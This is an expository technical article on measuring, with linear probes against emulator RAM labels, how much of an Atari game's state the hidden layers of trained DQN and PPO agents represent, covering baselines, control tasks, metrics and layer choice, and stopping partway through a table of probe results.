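# How much of the game state Atari agents represent, measured with linear probes and t-SNE maps

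## Deep Q-networks, hidden layers and the state of an Atari game

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by predicting how much reward will follow each available action. Its input is a short stack of recent screen images and its output is one prediction per action; the agent chooses the action with the highest prediction. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the standard version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They trained a separate network on each of 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. On 29 of the games, the DQN achieved more than 75% of a professional human tester's score.

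A deep Q-network learns to predict reward without being given labels for objects such as balls, bricks or submarines, so anything its hidden layers represent about them is a by-product of that learning. Researchers mainly use two tools to find out how much the layers represent. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts one fact about the game from a layer's activations. t-SNE draws the activations as points on a map, where near neighbours tend to stay near each other.

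### Reward, return and Q-value

An Atari agent's reward is the change in the game score since its last step. The score comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator-based test platform that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released for this kind of research. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards from a given moment on:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

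Mnih and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. Their agent chose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so a point 100 decisions ahead (under seven seconds) counted for 0.37 of an immediate point, and a point half a minute ahead counted for about 0.01.

A Q-value is the return an agent predicts for taking a given action now and playing well afterwards. In a Pong example from Mnih and colleagues, the network's Q-values for all actions were about 0.7 while the ball was approaching the agent's paddle but still far away. A little later, when the paddle could reach the ball only by moving up, the Q-value of "up" stayed high and that of "down" fell to −0.9. The ball's position is therefore return-relevant, meaning that changing it changes the Q-value of at least one action.

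Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here s is the input at one moment, a the action the agent took, r the reward that followed and s′ the next input. The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights, updated only periodically. The average is over moments drawn at random from a memory of the last million frames. If r is 0 and the highest Q-value at the next moment is 0.8, the target is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and training moves Q(s,a) towards it. At the end of an episode the target is r alone. The formula has no term for the ball, the bricks or the remaining lives. Each sampled moment corrects the network through a single number, the error in the Q-value of the action the agent took.

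Two training conventions change what the return contains. The first is reward clipping, which counts every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so a target worth 200 points gives the same reward as one worth 10. Clipping lets the same learning rate work in games with very different scoring, but Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

The other convention ends a training episode as soon as the player loses a life. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Rainbow and IQN, two successors of DQN, also train this way. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues advised against it in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), partly because it relies on game-specific information. Under this convention, the return stops at the next death, so the number of lives left has little effect on the training target.

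### From four frames to one number per action

A raw Atari frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in 128 colours. Preprocessing takes each pixel's maximum value over the current and previous frames, because the console draws some objects only on alternate frames. It then keeps only the brightness, shrinks the picture to 84 × 84 and stacks the four most recent pictures. Successive pictures are four frames apart, so the stack spans a fifth of a second, which is enough to show which way a ball is moving.

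| Stage | Operation | Numbers it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four greyscale pictures | 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 |
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 = 5,184 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 |
| Final hidden layer | 512 fully connected units | 512 |
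| Output | one linear unit per action | 4 to 18 |

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture in steps (the stride) and produces one number at each stop. After every hidden layer, a rectifier replaces negative numbers with zero. The convolutional layers keep a coarse layout of the screen, since each activation depends on one known region of it. The final hidden layer loses that layout because each of its 512 units takes input from all 3,136 numbers in the previous layer, so an object's location can be represented only in the pattern across units. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant.

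### The state in the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), which hold almost everything a game carries from one frame to the next, such as the ball's x position, the number of lives and the bricks still standing. Each of these quantities is a state variable, and its value as read from the emulator's memory is a RAM label. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) identified which bytes hold which variables in 22 games, giving later researchers ready-made labels.

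The RAM is not the console's whole state, which also includes registers and timers, but Machado and colleagues note that the RAM and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the next state. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, found an exception in the six supported games that use a paddle controller, including Breakout and Pong. In these games the emulator stores the controller's rotation outside the RAM, so the 128 bytes alone do not determine what happens next. This matters little for probing, because Anand and colleagues found a RAM label for the player's on-screen paddle in both Breakout and Pong.

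A standard DQN receives none of these bytes, although *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) describes deep Q-learning agents that take the RAM as input, with or without the screen. The standard DQN receives only the picture, which the console computes afresh from the state; *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) points out that there is no separate screen buffer. The picture therefore can't contain more information than the state, and it often contains less. An undrawn countdown and the contents of a room the player has left are in memory but not on the screen, so different states can look identical. Preprocessing removes a little more information by turning two colours of equal brightness into the same grey and shrinking a shot two pixels wide to about one.

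### Value-based agents and PPO

DQN and Rainbow are value-based agents, which choose the action with the highest learned Q-value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train a network to output a probability for each action, and they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The expectation comes from a learned value estimate, which does not choose the action.

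This difference affects what the hidden layers need to represent. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. It needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", to act perfectly, but it needs more to predict its return, which also depends on the parts still to come. They also trained PPO agents on a suite of generated video games, using separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value. Compared with a shared network, information about which moments follow one another was 96% lower in the action network and 324% higher in the value network. In a shared network, both objectives shape the same features, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whichever loss dominates can make those features worse for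 the other objective.

Many published probing results come from PPO agents, including those of Anand and colleagues, whose agent saw one full-size frame at a time instead of four small ones. Such an agent can fail to represent a variable for reasons that do not apply to a DQN.

### Visible, present, decodable, used

In the submarine game Seaquest, surfacing with a rescued diver on board refills the air supply, but the player loses a life by surfacing without one. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that only a few pixels show whether the submarine carries a diver. Saying that a DQN "knows" about the diver could mean any of four things.

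The diver is visible if whether one is on board can be determined from the input frames. This information is present in a layer if some function of the layer's activations, however complicated, could recover it. It is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it, so that a linear probe succeeds on held-out data. The network uses the information if changing what the layer encodes about the diver would change the Q-values.

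A variable must be present to be decoded or used, but its presence guarantees neither. Bellemare and colleagues illustrated the difference between presence and decodability in 2012, when they gave a linear learning agent the console's 1,024 bits of memory, plus every pairwise combination, instead of the screen. The agent scored 44 points at Boxing, against 16 for the best image-based agent, but did far worse at H.E.R.O., with 3,281 against 6,459. Overall it did not outperform the image-based agents, although its input was the game state itself. The researchers concluded that the screen carries structure that is hard to extract from the memory bits.

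A probe can easily decode information that a network doesn't use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, probed an untrained network for the identity of handwritten digits, and its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Those layers had learned nothing about digits, so a probe result on a trained agent means little without a random-network baseline, which is the result of the same probe on an untrained network. To test whether an agent uses the information, an experimenter has to change the agent's activations and observe the effect. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, shifts the activations along the direction a probe has found and checks whether the preferred action changes as the rules of the task predict.

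### Why a layer can lose information but never add any

A DQN's layers are deterministic: the same input always gives the same activations. If two screens produce identical activations in one layer, every later layer must treat them identically too. Alain and Bengio state the general rule, the data processing inequality. When Z depends on X only through Y,

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Take X as the game state, Y as one layer and Z as the next. The weights do contain lessons from training, such as how a ball bounces, but those concern the game in general and cannot say where the ball is now. If a probe does well on a variable that the frames do not show, it is exploiting a correlation, perhaps between an undrawn timer and the number of enemies left.

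The network can easily lose information, because a rectifier turns every negative number into zero and the step from 3,136 numbers to 512 is a bottleneck. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild patches of a layer's input from its output in nine image-classification networks. In seven of them, excluding layers with 1 × 1 filters, the share of variance recovered fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. How much a layer compressed the actual variation in its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. These networks were not game-playing agents, and the figures are lower bounds on what remained, because wider decoders recovered more.

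A network's layers can rearrange information so that a variable becomes easier to read, even while the total information shrinks. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% after an early block to 31% near the output. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) cautions against interpreting such a drop as the recovery of lost information, because the information was already in the earlier layers and only became easier for a linear probe to pick up. The same could happen in a DQN, where a probe might read the ball's position poorly from an early layer but well from a late one.

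### Two expectations

A trained DQN might be expected to represent much of the true game state, because playing well seems to require it. Predicting the return in Breakout, for example, means anticipating where the ball will go and which bricks it will hit. The network's output fits this expectation. Mnih and colleagues report that the predicted value rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, before the points were scored. Zahavy and colleagues go further and conclude that a DQN learns an internal model of its game without being explicitly trained to do so.

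The opposing expectation is that reward training keeps only what predicts return. If two screens have the same Q-value for every action, the network can give them the same activations without increasing the loss. Mnih and colleagues wrote that reward shapes the features towards whatever helps estimate value. The network is unlikely to lack room for the full game state, since 512 activations stored as 32-bit numbers take up sixteen times the console's memory.

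Evidence from agents that are not value-based complicates both views. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports on PPO agents with a recurrent memory in a foraging world. Without an extra training objective for predicting position, position could no longer be decoded above chance, and the agents also performed worse. Position was therefore useful, but the agents had not learned it from reward alone. Allchin used A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, to train agents to steer a hidden counter. With five times the training, reward on one task rose from 51% to 95% of the best achievable, and the probe's lead over always guessing the most common state rose from 2 to 34 percentage points. On another task, reward and probe accuracy both stayed at chance level. Across his experiments, agents rarely earned high reward when the state could not be decoded.

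Under both expectations, a competent Pong agent keeps track of the ball. They differ on variables that are visible on screen but make little difference to future reward, such as the current score in most games, or the number of lives left when training episodes end at each death. If a probe fails to recover one of these variables, the network may not represent it because it adds little to predictions of future reward. A failure to recover the ball's position would need another explanation. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing precisely what information a value network can discard without making its predictions worse.

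## Setting up a linear probe against emulator memory

To probe a trained agent, an experimenter records the network's activations and the matching RAM labels during play, then fits a linear model to predict the labels from the activations. Several choices in this procedure can change the probe's score even if the network stays the same.

### Labels from commented game code

The Arcade Learning Environment exposes the console's memory at every step but doesn't document what the bytes mean. Anand and colleagues worked out the meanings from commented disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine code annotated by Atari enthusiasts. They released the result as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), a wrapper around the emulator that returns a named label for each variable with every frame. It sorts the labels for its 22 games into five categories.

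| Category | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the agent | 39 | Ms. Pac-Man's x and y, the player's paddle in Pong |
| Position of small objects | 27 | the ball in Breakout and Pong, the torpedo in Seaquest |
| Position of other objects | 124 | the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the ice floes in Frostbite |
| Score, clock, lives and display | 49 | the oxygen meter in Seaquest |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | the bricks in Breakout, the room number in Montezuma's Revenge |

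The printed total is 308 labels, although the categories add up to 309. The difference comes from Asteroids, whose five counts sum to 42 while its printed total is 41.

The labels are spread unevenly. Asteroids has 30 labels just for other objects, while Pitfall, Q\*bert and River Raid have five labels each in total. In Breakout, 31 of the 35 labels are miscellaneous, so the ball would have very little effect on a plain average over all 35. Anand and colleagues average across categories instead, so the ball's two coordinates count as much as the 31 miscellaneous labels together.

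The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces the code's instructions, which include the 17 labels for one early moment of Ms. Pac-Man. The player is at x = 88, y = 98, the ghost count is 3, and no dots have been eaten. The label for lives is 2 while the emulator's life counter is 3, but this difference in convention doesn't affect a probe. The fruit's coordinates are more of a problem, since both are 0 because no fruit has appeared yet. A probe can get all such frames right by detecting that there is no fruit, so its score then reflects the fruit's presence more than its position.

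In *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images*, Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by leaving out frames in which a variable had no value, such as an enemy's position when no enemy was in view. They probed image networks rather than agents, on three 3D games.

Another tool, OCAtari, has a *RAM extraction mode* that turns the console's memory into a list of objects. Each object has a category such as "Player" or "Ball", a position in image pixels, a width and height, and its position at the previous time step. Subtracting the previous position from the current one gives a velocity label. For example, a ball that moves from x = 80 to x = 84 in one step is moving right at four pixels per step. AtariARI has no velocity label for Pong, because its six labels for that game cover only positions and scores.

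### Labels for things the network cannot see

The emulator labels every frame with a variable's value, even if the network's input doesn't show that variable. In the football game that Trivedi and colleagues used, for example, the 94 variables include the position and direction of all 22 players, but the camera shows only some of the players at a time. Their best encoder, trained on unlabelled images, recovered the football variables with an average R² of 0.27 (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average). The best averages in their shooting and driving games were 0.81 and 0.89. Part of the gap may come from the players' small size, and part from the difficulty of predicting directions of movement from a single image.

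Cropping, like a limited camera, can remove information from the agent's input. If preprocessing crops the frame to the playing field, the agent never receives the printed score, so a low probe result for the score isn't evidence that training discarded it. Estimating velocity requires more than one frame, so a velocity label is a fair test of a standard DQN, which takes several frames as input, but not of the single-frame encoders of Anand and colleagues.

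According to the AtariARI instructions, the labels are meant for full-size frames of 210 × 160 pixels, and probing results will be inaccurate on smaller ones. A standard DQN's input is 84 × 84 pixels, so each column covers about 1.9 columns of the original and each row covers 2.5 rows. Two neighbouring ball positions can therefore differ only by a slight change in the brightness of one or two pixels. Because the input does not clearly show the exact byte, a score that allows for small errors suits a DQN better.

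### Collecting frames

Anand and colleagues built two sets of frames, one from a player that acted at random and one from a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. At each step, the PPO agent took a completely random action with probability 0.2 and otherwise sampled from its own action probabilities. Eight differently initialized copies gathered the frames for more variety.

The choice of player determines which game situations appear in a probe's data. A random player in Breakout seldom clears many bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, even the PPO agent scored nothing, so its frames probably cover little of the game. The choice of player affects probe results even for an untrained network, which averaged an F1 score (from 0 to 1, explained below) of 0.44 on the random player's frames and 0.38 on the PPO agent's. In Breakout its score fell from 0.51 to 0.34, while in Bowling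 it rose from 0.48 to 0.61. Probe results are therefore comparable only if they come from the same frames, or at least from the same kind of player.

A skilled player also makes variables correlate. A good Pong player keeps its paddle level with the approaching ball, so a probe can predict the ball's height from the height of the paddle, a much larger object. The probe then scores fairly well on the ball's height even if the layer represents only the paddle. When the player acts randomly, the paddle no longer follows the ball, and the probe's score drops.

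Allchin raises a related concern that probing an agent on its own play mixes how well the features track the state with how far the agent keeps the environment within a few states. He therefore reports a second probe, fitted to uniformly random play. But random play tests the agent mostly on situations that a trained player no longer encounters, so it is safer to use both kinds of frames.

Some variables hardly change during play, and a probe can score well on them by always giving the same answer. Anand and colleagues removed every variable with an entropy below 0.6. Entropy measures how evenly a variable spreads over its possible values:

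$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of frames in which the variable has the value k. If the logarithm has base 2, a variable with two values passes only when the rarer value appears in at least 15% of frames. With the natural logarithm, the threshold is 29%. Either threshold removes variables that record rare but important events. For example, a variable for whether a diver is aboard Seaquest's submarine would not pass if this were true in only one frame out of twenty. The cut also depends on the frames collected, so two players of the same game can produce different lists of variables.

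### Splitting by episode

The probe needs separate frames for training and testing. Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames, validated it on 5,000 and tested it on 10,000. At 15 frames a second, the training set is about 39 minutes of play and the test set about 11.

They made sure that no frame appeared in both the training and test sets, but removing exact duplicates leaves near-duplicates in place. If an experimenter shuffles 50,000 consecutive frames and trains on 70% of them, there is a 91% chance that a test frame has a training frame immediately before or after it, a fifteenth of a second away. That neighbour has almost the same picture and labels. A probe with many weights can therefore score well by matching each test frame to the most similar training frame, even if the layer has no general representation of the variable.

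Putting frames from the same episode in both the training and test sets inflates probe accuracy most for variables that change slowly. In Breakout, the wall may stay the same for several seconds, and its exact pattern of gaps may occur in only one episode. The probe can then learn to recognize the episode and return its brick labels.

Splitting by episode prevents this, because all frames of an episode go into the same set. The AtariARI code does so, returning separate training, validation and test episodes. Some overlap may remain in Breakout, because Anand and colleagues ended an episode whenever the player lost a life, and the wall carries over to the next life. Two episodes from the same game can therefore have nearly the same wall, so splitting by whole game is safer there than splitting by life.

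### Fitting the probe

The experimenter freezes the network before fitting the probe, so that the labels cannot change the features under test. For each frame, the chosen layer yields a list of activations z, with 256 numbers in the encoders of Anand and colleagues and 512 in a standard DQN's final hidden layer. A byte has 256 possible values, so the probe computes a weighted sum of z for each value k and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

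$$p(k\mid z)=\frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot z+b_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{255}e^{\,w_j\cdot z+b_j}}$$

Training changes only the weights w and the constants b. The loss for a frame is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | z), where y is the true byte. The loss is about 0.7 when the probe gives the true byte a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 when the probability is 1/100. Anand and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every variable. They lowered the learning rate when the validation loss stopped improving, and used the same signal to stop training early.

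Although the probe is simple, a 256-way classifier on 512 activations has 131,328 trainable parameters, nearly four times the number of training frames. It could therefore memorize some of the training data, which is one reason for the control tasks described later.

### F1 and its variants

Anand and colleagues report both accuracy, which is the share of frames where the probe's most probable value is the true one, and F1. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives mean F1 as an example of a metric for this kind of test. For a single value, such as "three lives left", F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it answers "three") and recall (how many of the frames with three lives it finds):

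$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

When a variable has many values, each value has its own F1 score, and the method of combining them makes a large difference to the result. Suppose the player has three lives in 80% of frames, two in 15% and one in 5%, and a probe always predicts "three". Its accuracy is 0.80. For the value three, precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The other two values score 0. Averaging the three scores equally gives 0.30, and weighting them by frequency gives 0.71.

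*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes another way to calculate F1, used for an agent in a box-pushing game, which treats every value as a separate yes-or-no question and pools the answers. Each mistake counts once as a false "yes" for the value the probe chose and once as a false "no" for the true value, so the pooled F1 equals the accuracy, 0.80 in this example. Anand and colleagues cannot have pooled this way, because always guessing the most common value gave them a mean accuracy of 0.24 but a mean F1 of 0.14.

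### Near misses and R²

A classifier treats the byte values as unrelated names, so predicting 101 for a ball at 100 is as wrong as predicting 7. Regression predicts a single number, ŷ = w·z + b, and R² measures how much smaller its squared errors are than those of always predicting the mean:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Take four frames in which the ball is at x = 60, 80, 100 and 120.

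| Predictions | Exact-byte accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 61, 79, 101, 119 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0.25 | −1.8 |
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 | 0 |

Exact-byte accuracy ranks the useless constant answer of 60 above predictions that are always within a pixel of the true value. R² falls below 0 on held-out frames when the predictions have a larger squared error than the mean would, as that constant does.

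Trivedi and colleagues used regression because the variables in their 3D games were continuous. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applies regression to AtariARI labels in Breakout and Pong. It probes world models, which learn to simulate a game, rather than value-based agents. The probe is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error. The paper computes R² with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 10,000 frames into five parts and using each part once as the test set.

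A classifier is the natural probe for labels whose numbers are only codes, such as the room number in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man's direction. Regression is the wrong choice for these labels because it treats the numbers as quantities, and room 4 is not twice room 2.

A softmax classifier and a linear regression can also give different results for the same ordered variable. For example, a layer might represent a position as an angle θ on a circle, with two activations equal to 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. Each position lies in its own direction from the circle's centre, so a softmax classifier can tell them all apart. But the position is not a weighted sum of the activations, and if θ is spread evenly from −π to π, the best linear regression reaches an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. A claim that a variable is linearly decodable should therefore specify the probe and the score.

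### Baselines

Anand and colleagues compared their probe scores with three reference points: a classifier that always guesses the most common value in the training set, a probe on a network with random weights, and an encoder trained together with its probe on the labels themselves. These are the mean F1 scores on the random player's frames:

| Category | Most common value | Untrained network | Encoder trained on the labels |
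|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Small-object position | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Other-object position | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

An F1 of 0.5 would be a good result for a ball, where an untrained network gets 0.19, but it would be worse than an untrained network's result for the score or the number of lives. Small objects are hard even for an encoder with access to the labels, so a trained agent's low F1 on them is weaker evidence of forgetting than a low F1 on the agent's own position.

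The label-trained encoder indicates how much a network of that design can extract from the frames. Anand and colleagues describe it as a best-case bound, but their own method, which trains an encoder on unlabelled frames, sometimes scored higher. It reached 0.96 against the label-trained encoder's 0.95 on the random player's frames from Bowling, and 0.65 against 0.61 on the PPO agent's frames from Tennis. A label-trained encoder can train badly or overfit, so its failure on a variable does not prove that the variable is invisible in the frames.

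Allchin uses a formula, which he calls recovery, to remove the advantage of guessing the most common value:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}}$$

The probe's accuracy on held-out frames is acc, and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. If the player has three lives in 80% of frames, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of 0.5, because it closes half the gap between maj and perfect accuracy. Allchin also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the probe's accuracy across the true values, giving each value equal weight. Always answering "three" scores one third on that measure, because it is right for one of the three values.

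Recovery includes what an untrained network provides. With the mean accuracies of Anand and colleagues (0.24 for guessing, 0.48 for the untrained network and 0.82 for the label-trained encoder), the formula gives a recovery of 0.32 for the untrained network and 0.76 for the label-trained encoder. A trained agent with a recovery of 0.3 would therefore have no advantage over an untrained network.

### Why random weights do so well

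An untrained convolutional network can preserve positions because of its structure. Even a random filter responds differently to a ball than to empty background, and this response occurs where the ball is. A linear probe can then estimate the ball's x position by weighting each unit according to its column.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) used linear regression to predict the position of a ball and the heights of two paddles from the outputs of each of six frozen encoders. Each encoder had 3,136 outputs, the same number as a standard DQN's third convolutional layer. The paper fit the regressions on half of the screens from random play and tested them on the other half. R² was between 0.832 and 0.985.

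The untrained network of Anand and colleagues, by contrast, had an F1 of only 0.17 in Pong on random play. This does not conflict with the earlier result, because the measurements differed. Their probe used a 256-number summary instead of 3,136 convolutional outputs, and only exact byte predictions counted as correct, whereas the earlier measure gave credit for near misses. Their Pong average also includes the players' scores. An R² of 0.9 for a trained agent's ball position should be cited as evidence of learning only alongside the R² for random weights, measured at the same layer with the same probe.

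### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed because it learned the task itself from its thousands of labelled frames. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the list of numbers that ELMo, a language network, produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these random tags only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

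A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have done so largely by memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a probe with low selectivity may have used spurious features.

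*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the ideal solution to a control task simply memorizes each known word's tag and gives unknown words the most frequent tag. It objects that such a task may be too trivial to resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when an untrained network replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution. Control accuracy is more useful as a warning sign than as a correction to subtract from a result.

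Atari frames have no equivalent of a word that recurs thousands of times, so the control for sequences in *Refit the Probe* (2026) transfers more easily. It keeps each sequence of labels intact but assigns it to a different sequence of inputs. In Pong, this would mean pairing the screens of one game with the ball positions of another. The reassigned labels still change smoothly and have the same distribution of values, but they have no connection to the screens. On the paper's three synthetic sequence tasks, control accuracy stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy expected from position in the sequence alone. Probes trained on the correct labels reached at least 99.97% on two of the tasks.

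This control also exposes a bad split between training and test data. If neighbouring frames from one game are in both sets, a probe can learn the borrowed labels of the training frames and predict the same labels for neighbouring test frames, which raises the control score. If the data is split by whole games, the score should stay near the baseline.

Shrinking the probe directly limits memorization. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Limiting the linear probe to ten intermediate numbers raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help.

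### Nonlinear probes

A failed linear probe is usually taken to show only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes. A second probe, a small network with one or two hidden layers, helps distinguish a variable that is encoded nonlinearly from one that is missing. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* fits such a probe alongside every linear one and uses the difference in R² to measure nonlinear structure. It calls this difference the "selectivity gap", an unfortunate name because the measure does not involve control tasks.

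The more flexible probe often adds little. On some of the sequence models in *Refit the Probe*, replacing the linear probe with a one-hidden-layer network raised the result from 0.961 to 0.969 and from 0.804 to 0.852, and on another it lowered the result from 0.560 to 0.525. Hewitt and Liang found a gain on a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, where the larger probe reached 92.3% accuracy and the linear probe 89.0%. But the larger probe's control accuracy was 93.0%, so memorization could account for the whole gain.

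A more powerful probe's success is weaker evidence about the network, because a large enough probe could find the ball in the raw pixels. If such a probe found the ball in a DQN's first layer, it would only confirm that the ball was on the screen. Trivedi and colleagues kept their probes linear because they wanted to evaluate the encoder and not the regression model. For an agent, a nonlinear probe is most useful after a linear probe has failed. If the nonlinear probe succeeds on held-out games without a high control score, the layer still contains the variable. If it also fails, the layer is more likely to have lost the variable, though a better probe might still find it.

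### Choosing a layer

The final hidden layer of a standard DQN is the natural first layer to probe, because the output layer computes weighted sums of its activations, just as a linear regression probe does. The output layer could therefore directly use any information the probe recovers, although it may not. The probe should take the activations after the rectifier, because those are the output layer's inputs.

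Probing earlier layers helps locate where information is lost. If the ball's position is decodable from the third convolutional layer but not from the final hidden layer, the last step has either discarded it or made it harder to decode. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the layers differ in size. A 256-way classifier on the 3,136 outputs of the third convolution has 803,072 parameters, about six times as many as one on the final hidden layer, so it can more easily memorize individual screens.

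Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They attribute this to the probe relying more on word identity in the first layer, where it is easier to read. Even an untrained version of the network reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Judging by accuracy alone, someone might have concluded that training had added almost nothing to the second layer.

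The equivalent precaution for an Atari agent is to run the random-network baseline and the control task separately for every layer, and to give each probe a similar capacity, for example by reducing each layer's activations to the same small number of intermediate values. The Sokoban researchers probed single layers and also all three layers joined together. A joined probe can show whether a variable can be decoded from the network as a whole, but not from which layers.

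The table lists the main sources of error, the direction in which each pushes the score, and the sign that gives it away.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| One value fills most frames | too high | recovery is near 0 although accuracy is high |
| The label has a placeholder when the object is absent | too high | the score falls when only frames with the object count |
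| The network's structure preserves the variable without training | too high | random weights score about as well |
| Neighbouring frames are in both the training and the test set | too high | the score falls when whole games are kept apart |
| The probe memorizes | too high | the control task also scores well above its baseline |
| A correlated variable stands in for the target | too high | the score falls on play in which the two come apart |
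| The input does not show the variable | too low | an encoder trained on the labels fails as well |
| Near misses count as errors | too low | R² is high although F1 is low |
| The layer represents the variable nonlinearly | too low | a small nonlinear probe does much better on held-out games |
| One layer gives the probe more weights than another | distorts comparisons between layers | the gap shrinks when both probes have the same capacity |

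## What linear probes have found in trained agents

The broadest published probe test of trained Atari agents is in an appendix to the paper that introduced AtariARI. Anand and colleagues trained a PPO agent on each of the 22 games, froze its network and probed its features for the RAM labels. The mean F1 score was 0.27. A copy of the encoder with random weights scored 0.38 on the same frames.

### PPO agents against an untrained network

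Each agent consisted of the convolutional encoder used throughout the paper, which outputs 256 numbers, and two linear layers on top of it, one for the action probabilities and one for the value estimate. The probe received the same 256 numbers as these two layers. The paper gives the length of training as 50 million frames in one place and 50 million timesteps in another, which would be four times as much play because each action lasted four frames. The frames for the probes came from the PPO agents' own games.

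The table gives the F1 scores for each game, starting with the games in which the PPO features fell furthest behind the untrained network.

| Game | Agent's average score | Most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Venture | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
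| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| River Raid | 20,632 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Video Pinball | 356,362 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Frostbite | 3,561 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
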